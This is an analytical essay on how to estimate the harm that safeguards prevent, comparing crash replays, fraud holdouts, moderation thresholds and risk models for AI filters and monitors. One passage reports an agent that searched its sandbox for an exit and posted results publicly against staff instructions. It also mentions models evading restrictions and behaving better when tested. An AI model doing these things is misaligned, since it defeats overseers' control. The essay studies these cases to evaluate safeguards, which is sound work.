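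An assumption that makes crashes more likely has opposite effects depending on whether a replay adds a safeguard or removes one. In the Chandler study, the other car never reacts, which makes crashes harder to avoid and Waymo's software look worse. That is a cautious choice when a company is testing its own product. If the replay removes the safeguard, the same assumption produces more crashes and makes the safeguard look better. Keeping only the worst of several runs also makes it look better. An AI company that copied these choices when replaying the events where its safeguard fired would exaggerate the harm the safeguard had prevented.

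### Two model drivers and two answers

*Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes* (Solin, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, shows how much a replay's result can depend on the simulated human. Solin replayed crashes from Volvo's accident records in which one car changed lanes into another's path. He simulated each of two reference drivers in the car that was keeping its lane. Both come from a United Nations regulation, which uses them to judge whether a human could have prevented a crash.

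One of them, the Competent and Careful Driver Model, responds only after the other car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres out of its usual position. It then allows 0.4 seconds for the driver to notice and another 0.75 seconds for braking to start. The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, continually estimates the danger and brakes accordingly.

In 13 of the crashes, the other car started out fully ahead and the front of the lane-keeping car hit it. The Competent and Careful Driver avoided five of these (38.5%). Solin excluded two crashes in which the Fuzzy Safety Model had started braking well before the lane change, and that model avoided nine of the remaining 11 (81.8%).

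With so few crashes, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 17.7% to 64.5% for the first model and from 52.3% to 94.9% for the second, the Fuzzy Safety Model. Even if we count both set-aside crashes as failures, the second model avoids nine of 13, or 69%. Across all 48 crashes in the thesis, including many in which the other car came in from the side, the shares avoided fall to 10.9% and 19.6%, because neither model reacts to a car that isn't ahead of it.

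Suppose a new braking system avoided all 13 crashes. It would get credit for preventing eight if judged against the Competent and Careful Driver, but for two of the 11 if judged against the Fuzzy Safety Model. Solin can't tell which model is wrong, or whether both are. He cites an earlier study of near-crashes in which the Competent and Careful Driver reacted later than typical people, sometimes turning a near-crash into a crash, while the Fuzzy Safety Model reacted earlier than most people.

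### How to make replays more trustworthy

One way to reduce this problem is to simulate a range of reactions instead of a single one. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nuro, another company developing driverless cars, does this. The method simulates each conflict with many possible reaction times and weights the outcomes by how common those times are. In one example, a cyclist rides out in front of a car, with a 20% chance of an injury, a 30% chance of damage only and a 50% chance of no collision. Adding up the collision probabilities across many conflicts gives an expected number of crashes.

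This also lets researchers check the human model against reality. Nuro's researchers applied the model to more than 300 real collisions and near-collisions, and it predicted a total number of collisions within 1% of the actual number. That is encouraging, although errors in individual cases can cancel out in a total. The simulated car needs checking too. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses a closed track to test whether, for example, hard braking in the simulator matches hard braking in the real car.

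Researchers have also tried to agree on common rules. Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, present the work of a group of 31 organisations on the baseline, meaning the set of cases that a study runs without the safeguard. They identify three ways to build one:

- Replay real events exactly as recorded. This stays closest to what happened, but the number of cases is limited, and crash records often cover only about five seconds.
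- Vary real events to fill in missing details. One German study tried up to 729 combinations of speed and braking for each crash. The extra runs help with uncertainty about a crash but don't make the set of crashes any more representative.
- Generate artificial events from statistics. A study of pedestrian protection simulated 100 million street crossings with the safeguard. This gives as many cases as anyone could want, provided the analyst understands how such crashes come about.

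For replays of real events, Wimmer and colleagues' main advice is to simulate the harm both with and without the safeguard. When the same simulator produces both outcomes, many of its flaws affect both and cancel out. If the harm without the safeguard comes from the record and only the harm with it is simulated, any flaw in the simulator looks like an effect of the safeguard. Wimmer and colleagues also recommend comparing the results case by case.

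### Replaying a blocked request or a stopped agent

AI companies have some advantages over crash investigators. They don't have to infer what happened from skid marks, because they can log every word of a conversation and every command an agent runs. They also have the actual model, so they don't need to build a simulation of it. Sending a flagged request to the model with the filter off is already a simple replay. A fuller version would go like this:

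1. When a safeguard fires, save the conversation, the model's instructions and the exact version of the model. For an agent, also save a copy of the files and tools it was using.
2. Restore everything in a closed test environment, with imitations of outside services so that nothing the agent does can affect the real world.
3. Continue from the moment of the firing many times with the safeguard off, and many times with it on.
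4. Grade how much harm each run would have caused.

If the company replays a random sample of its firings, it can estimate the total:

prevented harm ≈ N × average(H_off − H_on)

N is the number of times the safeguard fired. For each firing, H_off is the average harm across the runs with the safeguard off, and H_on is the average harm across the runs with it on. H_on includes any harm the safeguard causes, such as lost work when a monitor stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

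Repetition matters more here than it did for Waymo, whose five runs of each crash barely differed, because a language model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If the model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of runs, a single replay will miss it 19 times out of 20, but 50 replays have a 92% chance of showing it at least once. The company should use the average of the runs rather than the worst one, because prevented harm is an expected value.

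As an invented example, suppose a monitor stops a coding agent that is about to delete a customer's database. The company replays the session 100 times with the monitor off:

| What the agent does | Runs | Damage in each | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the command and doesn't run it | 40 | $0 | $0 |
| Deletes the database but leaves the backup | 45 | $5,000 | $2,250 |
| Deletes the database and the backup | 15 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
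| Average | | | $32,250 |

If stopping the agent costs the customer $250 in lost time, this firing prevented $32,000 of harm. That figure assumes nobody was watching. If the user would have noticed and interrupted half of the destructive runs, it falls to just under $16,000. The company has to guess how the user would have behaved, just as someone replaying a crash has to guess what the other driver would have done.

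The replay should start from the moment of the firing if the aim is to estimate what that particular firing prevented, because it then shows what would probably have happened on that occasion. Starting from the beginning of the task instead estimates how often such a task goes wrong, and in many runs the agent may never reach the dangerous step.

A company can test its replays much as Nuro tested its driver model. It has many sessions that no safeguard interrupted, so it could restart some of them partway through and compare the results with how the real sessions ended. If agents damage something in 3% of the replays but did so in only 1% of the real sessions, the test environment is making them look more dangerous than they are. Replays could also make agents look safer than they are, for example if a model recognises that it is in a test and behaves better.

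### OpenAI's replay of earlier incidents

OpenAI has used replays to decide whether an agent was safe enough to bring back. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, quotes one incident from OpenAI's account, in which staff had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to a public code-sharing website.

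OpenAI paused access, retrained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

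This is good evidence that the new safeguards work better on failures OpenAI already knew about. It is weaker evidence about new failures, because OpenAI designed the safeguards using what it learned from the earlier ones. In Waymo's takeover study, Schwall and colleagues avoided a similar problem by running the software that had been in the car at the time. The latest version had benefited from lessons drawn from those same takeovers and could have given misleading results. OpenAI could get a fairer test by setting aside some incidents, designing the safeguards without them, and replaying those incidents at the end.

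Mowshowitz objects instead that the model still tries to get around its restrictions and that OpenAI has mostly become better at catching it. That matters for deciding whether to use the model at all, but for estimating prevented harm, it means the monitor has more to prevent. OpenAI's replay measures how many bad actions the safeguards catch, not how much damage those actions would have done. To estimate the damage, the company would need to let the actions finish in a copy of the environment and grade the results. It would also need a random sample of firings, since environments chosen because something went wrong in them are a poor guide to the average firing.

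### What a replay cannot supply

The amount of harm that a firing prevents is the product of five terms, and how many of them a replay can supply depends on the safeguard:

| Term | Filter on a chatbot | Monitor on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The request or action was harmful | No, a reviewer has to judge | Partly, by showing what the action leads to |
| The model would have gone ahead | Yes | Yes |
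| The person would have acted | No | Often not needed, because the agent acts |
| The act would have succeeded | No | Yes, if the copied environment is accurate |
| Severity | No | Partly, for damage to the copied systems |

For a filter, the replay ends with the model's answer. Suppose someone asks how to make a poisonous gas and the filter blocks the request. The company runs the request 100 times without the filter, and the model answers 30 times. A chemist finds that 12 of those answers would work. The company now has a good estimate of the person's chance of getting usable instructions from that request, which is 12%. But it learns nothing from the replay about the person or what they would have done with the instructions.

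The problem is worse for a crisis intervention. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, the company can generate a hundred replies the model might have sent instead, but it can't observe how the user would have felt after reading any of them.

Another language model could play the user, which may be reasonable for predicting simple behavior, such as whether someone would rephrase a question after a vague answer. For anything more serious, this raises the same problem as Solin's two drivers. Waymo could fit its model of human reactions to recordings of real people in near-crashes, but AI companies have no comparable record of what people do after a chatbot gives them dangerous instructions, so they would have to estimate this from other evidence.

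## The third view: withhold the safeguard from some cases and watch

People who hold the third view want the company to run an experiment in which it leaves the safeguard off in some randomly chosen cases and compares the outcomes with those in all other cases.

Withholding the safeguard at random is the only method that removes the differences between protected and unprotected cases by design. An analyst who compares belted with unbelted drivers has to think of every way the two groups differ and adjust for it. Random assignment evens out all the differences on average, including ones nobody has thought of, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to leave. An experiment also doesn't need the model of human behaviour that a replay depends on, because analysts can observe what people actually do.

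In the trial of implanted defibrillators, for example, the devices delivered far more shocks than the number of deaths and cardiac arrests they prevented. The researchers could not have learned this from the devices' records. They learned it from the patients who were randomly assigned not to get a device.

### Letting some fraud through

Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, has run this kind of experiment on its fraud filter. The filter scores each payment from 0 to 100 and blocks those with high scores. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that if a company trains a second fraud model a year after the first, the second may perform much worse because the first blocked much of the fraud it needed to learn from.

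Stripe's solution was a holdout. It let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then waited to see whether the cardholders disputed the charges, which can take two months.

In Manapat's illustration, the filter flags 100,000 of a million payments. The company lets 5,000 of these (5%) through, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through stands for 20 flagged ones, so about 80,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored too low for the filter to flag, so it catches about 89% of all fraud.

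The same numbers give an estimate of prevented harm. The filter blocked 95,000 payments, of which about 76,000 were fraudulent and 19,000 legitimate. Counting every blocked payment as a prevented fraud would overstate the total by a quarter.

In general, the estimate weights each case by the inverse of its chance of being let through:

prevented harm ≈ Σ hᵢ × (1/pᵢ − 1)

The sum covers only the cases the company let through. For each one, hᵢ is the harm that followed and pᵢ is the probability of letting it through. When pᵢ is 5%, each fraud represents 19 others that the filter blocked.

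The probability doesn't have to be the same for every case. Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the company is least sure, and very few with the highest scores, which are almost certainly fraud. Here is an invented example with 10,000 flagged payments in each band:

| Score | Share let through | Payments let through | Frauds among them | Weight (1/p) | Estimated frauds flagged | Estimated frauds prevented |
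|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69 | 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 70–89 | 5% | 500 | 350 | 20 | 7,000 | 6,650 |
| 90–100 | 1% | 100 | 95 | 100 | 9,500 | 9,405 |
| Total | | 2,600 | 1,045 | | 19,500 | 18,455 |

Without the weights, the company would have estimated that 40% of flagged payments were fraudulent, when the true figure is about 65%. A flat 5% holdout would have let through nearly as many frauds (975) but only 1,500 payments in total, so the company would have learned less about the doubtful cases.

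Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If the company lets through one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, a single fraud among them adds almost 10,000 to the total. Stripe tracked its filter's accuracy over a moving 90-day window, and Manapat says the figures jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the window.

Stripe also had to decide what to randomise. A thief whose card is declined will often try again, so Manapat suggests allowing or blocking all payments in a session together. Grouping attempts matters even more for an AI filter. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. An AI company should therefore randomise by user and watch for people who open several accounts.

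The formula leaves out substitution. For example, a thief might take the stolen card to a shop that uses another payment processor, where Stripe would not see the fraud. If a company can follow the cases it blocked, it should subtract from its estimate any harm that happened anyway.

### How large a holdout must be

Suppose one flagged case in 10,000 would lead to harm if the filter let it through. A holdout of 10,000 flagged cases would contain one harm on average, but it would have a 37% chance of containing none. Seeing none would still put an upper limit on the rate, but a company would need far more cases for a usable estimate.

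For rare events, the 95% margin of error as a fraction of the estimate is roughly 1.96/√k, where k is the number of harms observed. A 20% margin therefore requires observing about 96 harms. The last column below assumes a 5% holdout and a filter that flags one exchange in 2,000, as Anthropic's weapons filter did in shadow mode.

| Aim | Harms expected in the holdout | Flagged cases held out | Total exchanges needed |
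|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one harm | 3 | 30,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Estimate the rate to within 50% | 15 | 154,000 | 6 billion |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 96 | 960,000 | 38 billion |

If some harm happens even with the filter on, the company also has to measure harm in the protected group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a filter that halves the harm, it would need about 470,000 flagged cases in each group.

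These figures apply only if the company learns about every harm. If it hears about only one in ten, it must hold out 9.6 million flagged cases to observe 96 harms, and about 960 will occur.

If harm is rarer, the experiment takes longer, but the company must still let the same number of harms happen. For example, if one flagged case in 100 led to harm, 9,600 held-out cases would be enough, but about 96 of them would end in harm.

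### When withholding is defensible

For Stripe, 96 frauds is a small loss. Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for fraud that the company lets through on purpose. The cardholder can dispute the charge and get the money back, although the business that sold the goods usually bears the loss.

Withholding a safeguard is easiest to defend when the harm is frequent, mild and reversible. The experiment can be short if the harm is frequent, and the company can limit mild, reversible damage and compensate whoever suffers it. An AI company could reasonably deliver a small share of the messages its spam filter would block. With its customers' agreement, it could also let a coding agent make some flagged edits to backed-up files.

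A holdout is not defensible for a weapons filter, because the people who might die never agreed to take part. It is also hard to defend for a crisis intervention, because the chatbot would have to withhold information about help from a random group of suicidal users. The company could instead compare two kinds of help, such as giving a crisis line's number and offering to connect the user directly. That would show which works better, but not how much harm either prevents compared with doing nothing.

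A staggered rollout is a milder way to withhold a safeguard, because every customer eventually gets it. The company chooses the order at random. Suppose the company turns on an agent monitor for 250 of its 1,000 business customers each week. In the second week, 500 customers have the monitor and 500 don't. If agents wrongly delete files 20 times in the first group and 50 times in the second, the monitor has prevented about 30 incidents that week. A new model released during the week would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison.

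Few companies can launch a safeguard everywhere at once, so a staggered rollout may not make anyone wait longer than they would have anyway. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard, so it can miss harms that take months to appear. It also measures the safeguard before users have had much time to find ways around it.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Social media companies also have reasons not to withhold their safeguards at random. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, point out that leaving some users unmoderated would leave up content that may hurt others, and that malicious people could exploit the experiment. Earlier research on Reddit had used the unpredictable delay before human moderators acted, in effect an accidental staggered rollout. Automated moderation acts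 immediately, so the 2022 study needed a different approach.

One study used thresholds Facebook already had. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement scores every comment from 0 to 1. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment unless a reader changes a setting. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns its author. A comment just above the deletion threshold is much like one just below it, so comparing what happens after each gives the effect of deletion. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

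Some comments that score below the threshold are deleted because users report them, and some that score above it stay up because other systems exempt them. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if the chance of deletion rises from 10% to 60% at the threshold, and later violations fall by 0.06 per user, each deletion prevents 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 violations.

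The data cover 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults posted from June to August 2022. The researchers looked at comments within five percentage points of a threshold and gave more weight to the closest ones. They measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted.

| Outcome after a deletion | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | 95% confidence interval |
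|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking by a first-time offender, next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| All comments by that user, next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| Later rule-breaking in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| All later comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |

Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' rule-breaking over the following week. After 28 days they had broken the rules 0.19 fewer times each, but the study no longer found a clear effect on how much they commented. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, most of the improvement came from people other than the one whose comment Facebook had deleted. The study found no clear effect in longer threads or from hiding comments.

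This is good evidence that one firing can prevent harm well beyond the comment it removes. If Facebook deletes comments by 100 first-time offenders, it can expect about 19 fewer violations from them over four weeks. A count of firings would not include these prevented violations. But the violations are counted from moderation decisions, so someone who learned to make threats that the classifier misses would appear to have stopped making them.

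Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also note that their estimates apply only at the thresholds. Comments just below the deletion threshold are usually hidden, so the study measures the effect of deleting a comment instead of hiding it, which may be smaller than the effect of deleting it instead of doing nothing.

An AI company could use this design without switching off any protection, because its filter already lets through requests that score just below the threshold. But the design would provide little information about the most dangerous requests, since those should score far above it. It could also mislead if users can adjust their requests' scores. Someone who rewrites a request until the filter accepts it will end up just below the threshold, and is probably more determined than the people who gave up just above it.

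### Shadow mode and late action

A company that runs a safeguard in shadow mode can see what the safeguard would have blocked and what happened next. It can also run a new filter in shadow mode behind an old one that still blocks requests, to measure how much the new filter would add.

Anthropic does something close to this with its Claude models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude to assess each conversation right after it replies. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The user already has the reply, so the assessment can only lead to action later.

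On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But the percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier and don't show how many of the conversations would have led to harm.

A company can review a sample instead of everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of how it checks its staff's use of AI agents. One of its monitors reads 25% of the exchanges in which a common type of coding agent might take an impactful action. If that sample is random, each incident in it counts as four under the weighting method Stripe uses.

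How much a company can prevent by acting late depends on how quickly the harm happens. If someone asks on Monday for help growing a pathogen, the company might find the conversation on Tuesday, ban the account and alert the authorities before the person has bought any equipment. By then the company knows whether the model answered, how useful the answer was, and what the person asked next. But it can't take the answer back, so acting late is no substitute for a weapons filter that blocks the answer. The company also won't find out what the person would have done without the ban.

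When harm happens quickly, acting late can at most repair the damage. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup the next day, but a message to a suicidal user may arrive too late.

### Anthropic's accidental experiment

Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had mistakenly left its biological-weapons filters off on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. The company first released models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on those platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic thinks that someone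 planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. The system therefore sent nothing to reviewers and kept no record of what the filters would have flagged, but Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search for harmful biological content in everything people on these platforms had typed.

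| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts to test the models' safety | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more concerned that it might have other similar gaps, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right concern.

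The eleven months do not work as a holdout, so they don't show that the filters prevent very little. If logging had been on, the company would have had a shadow-mode trial covering 133 million exchanges, and could have compared the filters' verdicts directly with their verdicts on public traffic. The later search used a different tool, so a difference in the number of flags could come from the tool or from the people sending the requests. The search would also have missed any dangerous request that Sonnet 5 failed to recognise.

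The contractors also didn't represent the public well. They were doing paid work for a vendor that knew who they were, and many were asking dangerous questions because that was their job. Even if they had been typical users, 50,000 people would be far too few. If one user in a million would seriously try to build a biological weapon, a group this size would have a 95% chance of including no such user, so researchers would learn almost nothing about what the filters prevent from finding no attackers. Researchers can study part of the question more safely by giving volunteers harmless laboratory tasks, with or without AI, and measuring how far they get.

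## The fourth view: model the whole path to harm

Some harms are so severe that nobody wants to wait until there are enough cases to count. For a weapons filter, none of the first three methods can fully estimate the harm prevented. The company still has to decide whether to release the model and how strict to make the filter, and those decisions depend on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody has written it down.

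People who favour risk models want the company to write down each step on the path to harm, with a separate estimate for each. The other methods can supply some of these estimates. For example, replays can show how often a model complies.

Aviation regulators work this way because test flights alone can't show that a new design meets their safety rules. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), US rules require that failures which would prevent a plane from flying safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. One plane would have to fly for more than 114,000 years to cover that many hours.

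### NHTSA's forecast for automatic braking

NHTSA needed a forecast in 2024, when it required all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that meets a minimum standard. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency counted the deaths and injuries in crashes that the brakes could affect, then estimated how many would be prevented by vehicles that meet the standard.

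| | Rear-end crashes | Pedestrian crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year, 2016–2019 | 394 | 2,508 | 2,902 |
| Deaths the rule would prevent | 124 (31%) | 238 (9%) | 362 (12%) |
| Injuries a year, 2016–2019 | 142,611 | 19,511 | 162,122 |
| Injuries the rule would prevent | 21,649 (15%) | 2,672 (14%) | 24,321 (15%) |

NHTSA expects the standard to save 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries over the lifetime of one model year of vehicles. The agency also presents these as yearly figures, which is roughly right once every vehicle on the road meets the standard. It estimates the cost at $354 million a year, or between $550,000 and $680,000 for each life saved, after converting injuries into equivalent lives.

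The percentages in the table appear to measure only what the standard adds, not the effectiveness of automatic braking as a whole. NHTSA's baseline for costs assumes that every new vehicle already has some form of automatic braking but doesn't have to meet a standard, and the benefit estimates appear to use the same baseline.

The weakest input is how well the brakes will work on real roads. The tests that NHTSA proposed in 2023 exclude rain, snow and fog because results in those conditions are hard to repeat, but the pedestrian deaths in the forecast happened in all kinds of weather. Field data also leave this uncertain. NHTSA cited an IIHS estimate that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%, while PARTS later found only an 8.5% reduction in crashes that injured a pedestrian.

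In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light during preliminary tests. The low-light results matter for the forecast because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. By NHTSA's figures, a delay of two model years could lead to up to 724 more deaths, although the number will be lower if carmakers comply early or if the brakes would not have worked as well as the agency assumed.

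The new test results affect only one input to the forecast. An analyst can lower that input and recalculate without revising the number of people who die in these crashes.

### The same calculation for an AI safeguard

A forecast for an AI safeguard has to begin with people who choose to do harm. It has five steps:

1. Estimate how many people would try to cause this kind of harm in a year (N).
2. Estimate how many attempts each of them would make (A).
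3. Estimate an attempt's chance of success without AI (p₀) and with an AI system that has no safeguard (p₁).
4. Estimate the share of the AI system's help that the safeguard blocks (b).
5. Estimate the damage from a successful attempt (D).

prevented harm per year = N × A × (p₁ − p₀) × b × D

The difference between p₁ and p₀ is the AI system's uplift, and the formula assumes no substitution by other models.

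Murray and colleagues use a similar breakdown but recommend giving every input a range instead of a single value. Here is an invented example for a filter that blocks help with breaking into company networks. The last column shows how the answer changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Prevented harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
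| People who would try | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | $320,000 to $32 million |
| Attempts by each person | 1 | 2 | 4 | $1.6 million to $6.4 million |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | $2.4 million to $4 million |
| Chance of success with AI | 2% | 3% | 5% | $1.6 million to $6.4 million |
| Share of help blocked | 60% | 80% | 95% | $2.4 million to $3.8 million |
| Damage from a success | $200,000 | $1 million | $5 million | $640,000 to $16 million |

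The central values give an estimate of $3.2 million a year. The estimate falls to $6,000 if every input takes the value that makes the filter look least useful, and rises to $855 million if every input takes the opposite extreme. But it is unlikely that every input is that far off in the same direction, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

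Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. The answer then has a 90% chance of lying between about $160,000 and $64 million. Measured on a multiplicative scale, the number of people who would try accounts for nearly 60% of the uncertainty, the damage for almost 30%, and the share of help that the filter blocks for less than 1%.

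The filter's blocking rate is the input AI companies are best placed to measure, but knowing it exactly would barely change the range. Knowing the exact number of attackers instead would shrink the range to between about $470,000 and $22 million.

The central values also give the wrong headline figure, so the company should report the average across the simulated outcomes instead. In this example the average is about $17 million, five times the central figure, because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. It therefore depends heavily on how likely the analyst thinks those outcomes are.

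Comparisons between safeguards are much more reliable than estimates of the total harm prevented. A filter that blocks 95% of the help prevents 19% more harm than one that blocks 80%, however many attackers there are and however much damage each one does. A company choosing between two filters for the same threat may not need to know either number.

### Measuring how much AI helps

The best evidence on p₀ and p₁ comes from experiments that give some people AI and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Apart from safety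 training and a session on using AI, they got no instruction and had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

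With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The results for single steps look better for AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of the group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

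The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was modest. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people in the AI group found the models less helpful at the end than in the second week.

Because the classifiers were off, the difference between the groups is an estimate of the most a perfect filter could have prevented. If novices have a 1% chance of success without AI, AI adds 0.4 percentage points at a ratio of 1.4 and 1.62 points at a ratio of 2.62. At the bottom of the interval, AI lowers the chance of success, so a filter would increase the risk of harm by keeping bad advice from would-be attackers.

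The trial probably understates what AI can add now, because models have improved much since mid-2025. A determined attacker might also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. A company should treat the trial as evidence about p₁ for one generation of models and repeat it for later ones. This is slow and expensive when each trial needs a laboratory for a summer.

Computer-based tests are easier to repeat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. A study like this can show whether AI helps people plan or analyse an experiment, but not whether they can carry out the experiment. Hong and colleagues ran their trial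 largely because models that do well on written biology tests may not help much in the laboratory.

Even a perfect trial would only give a success rate, which researchers would still have to convert into expected harm. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti that starts from hypothetical results. For example, if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, how much more likely would an epidemic caused by a lone attacker become?

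### From effort to expected harm

The share of help that a filter blocks is hard to define, because people can keep trying after a refusal. A filter that blocks 95% of requests may offer little protection if the other 5% contain everything an attacker needs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) therefore measures a safeguard by how much time it adds to an attacker's work.

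A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues write one for an imaginary company that wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. The company worries about novices with less than $30,000 to spend. It pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how long they take to get help with a set of harmful requests. It then adds the time they would lose to account bans.

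Next, the company estimates the yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a success. p(t) is the chance of success for somebody who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries.

The company calculates R for a world without the assistant, a world with an unprotected assistant, and a world with the protected one. Only p(t) changes. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day, so that r requests to the unprotected assistant take r/Q days. If the safeguards add E(r) days of effort, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success:

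p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, everyone gives up after 20 weeks, and each success does $100 million of damage. The safeguards double the time everything takes, so 20 weeks with the protected assistant gets people only as far as ten weeks with the unprotected one.

| | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | $5 million |
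| Unprotected assistant | 4% | $40 million |
| Protected assistant | 1% | $10 million |

Clymer and colleagues are interested in the risk the company adds by releasing the protected assistant, which is the $5 million difference in harm between releasing it and releasing no assistant. The same calculation also gives the prevented harm, which is the $30 million difference between the unprotected assistant and the protected one.

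This approach explains how a safeguard can be useful even if a patient person can always get past it. Getting past it only has to take more time than most attackers are willing to spend. The approach also shows why a safeguard's value depends on who the attackers are. If everyone in the example were willing to work for 40 weeks instead of 20, they would get as far with the protected assistant as they now do in 20 weeks with the unprotected one, and their chance of success would be 4%.

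Safeguards can also fail suddenly, for instance if someone publishes an easy way around them. Clymer and colleagues simulate this and find that, with their example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the company's limit, because attempts to cause harm take a long time. Their imaginary company promises to fix such problems within one month, before the risk reaches that limit. This argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests, since the damage could be done before the company reacts.

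The model relies on six assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are false. One is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, which leaves out people the safeguards discourage from trying. Another is that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. They call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally more useful than no model.

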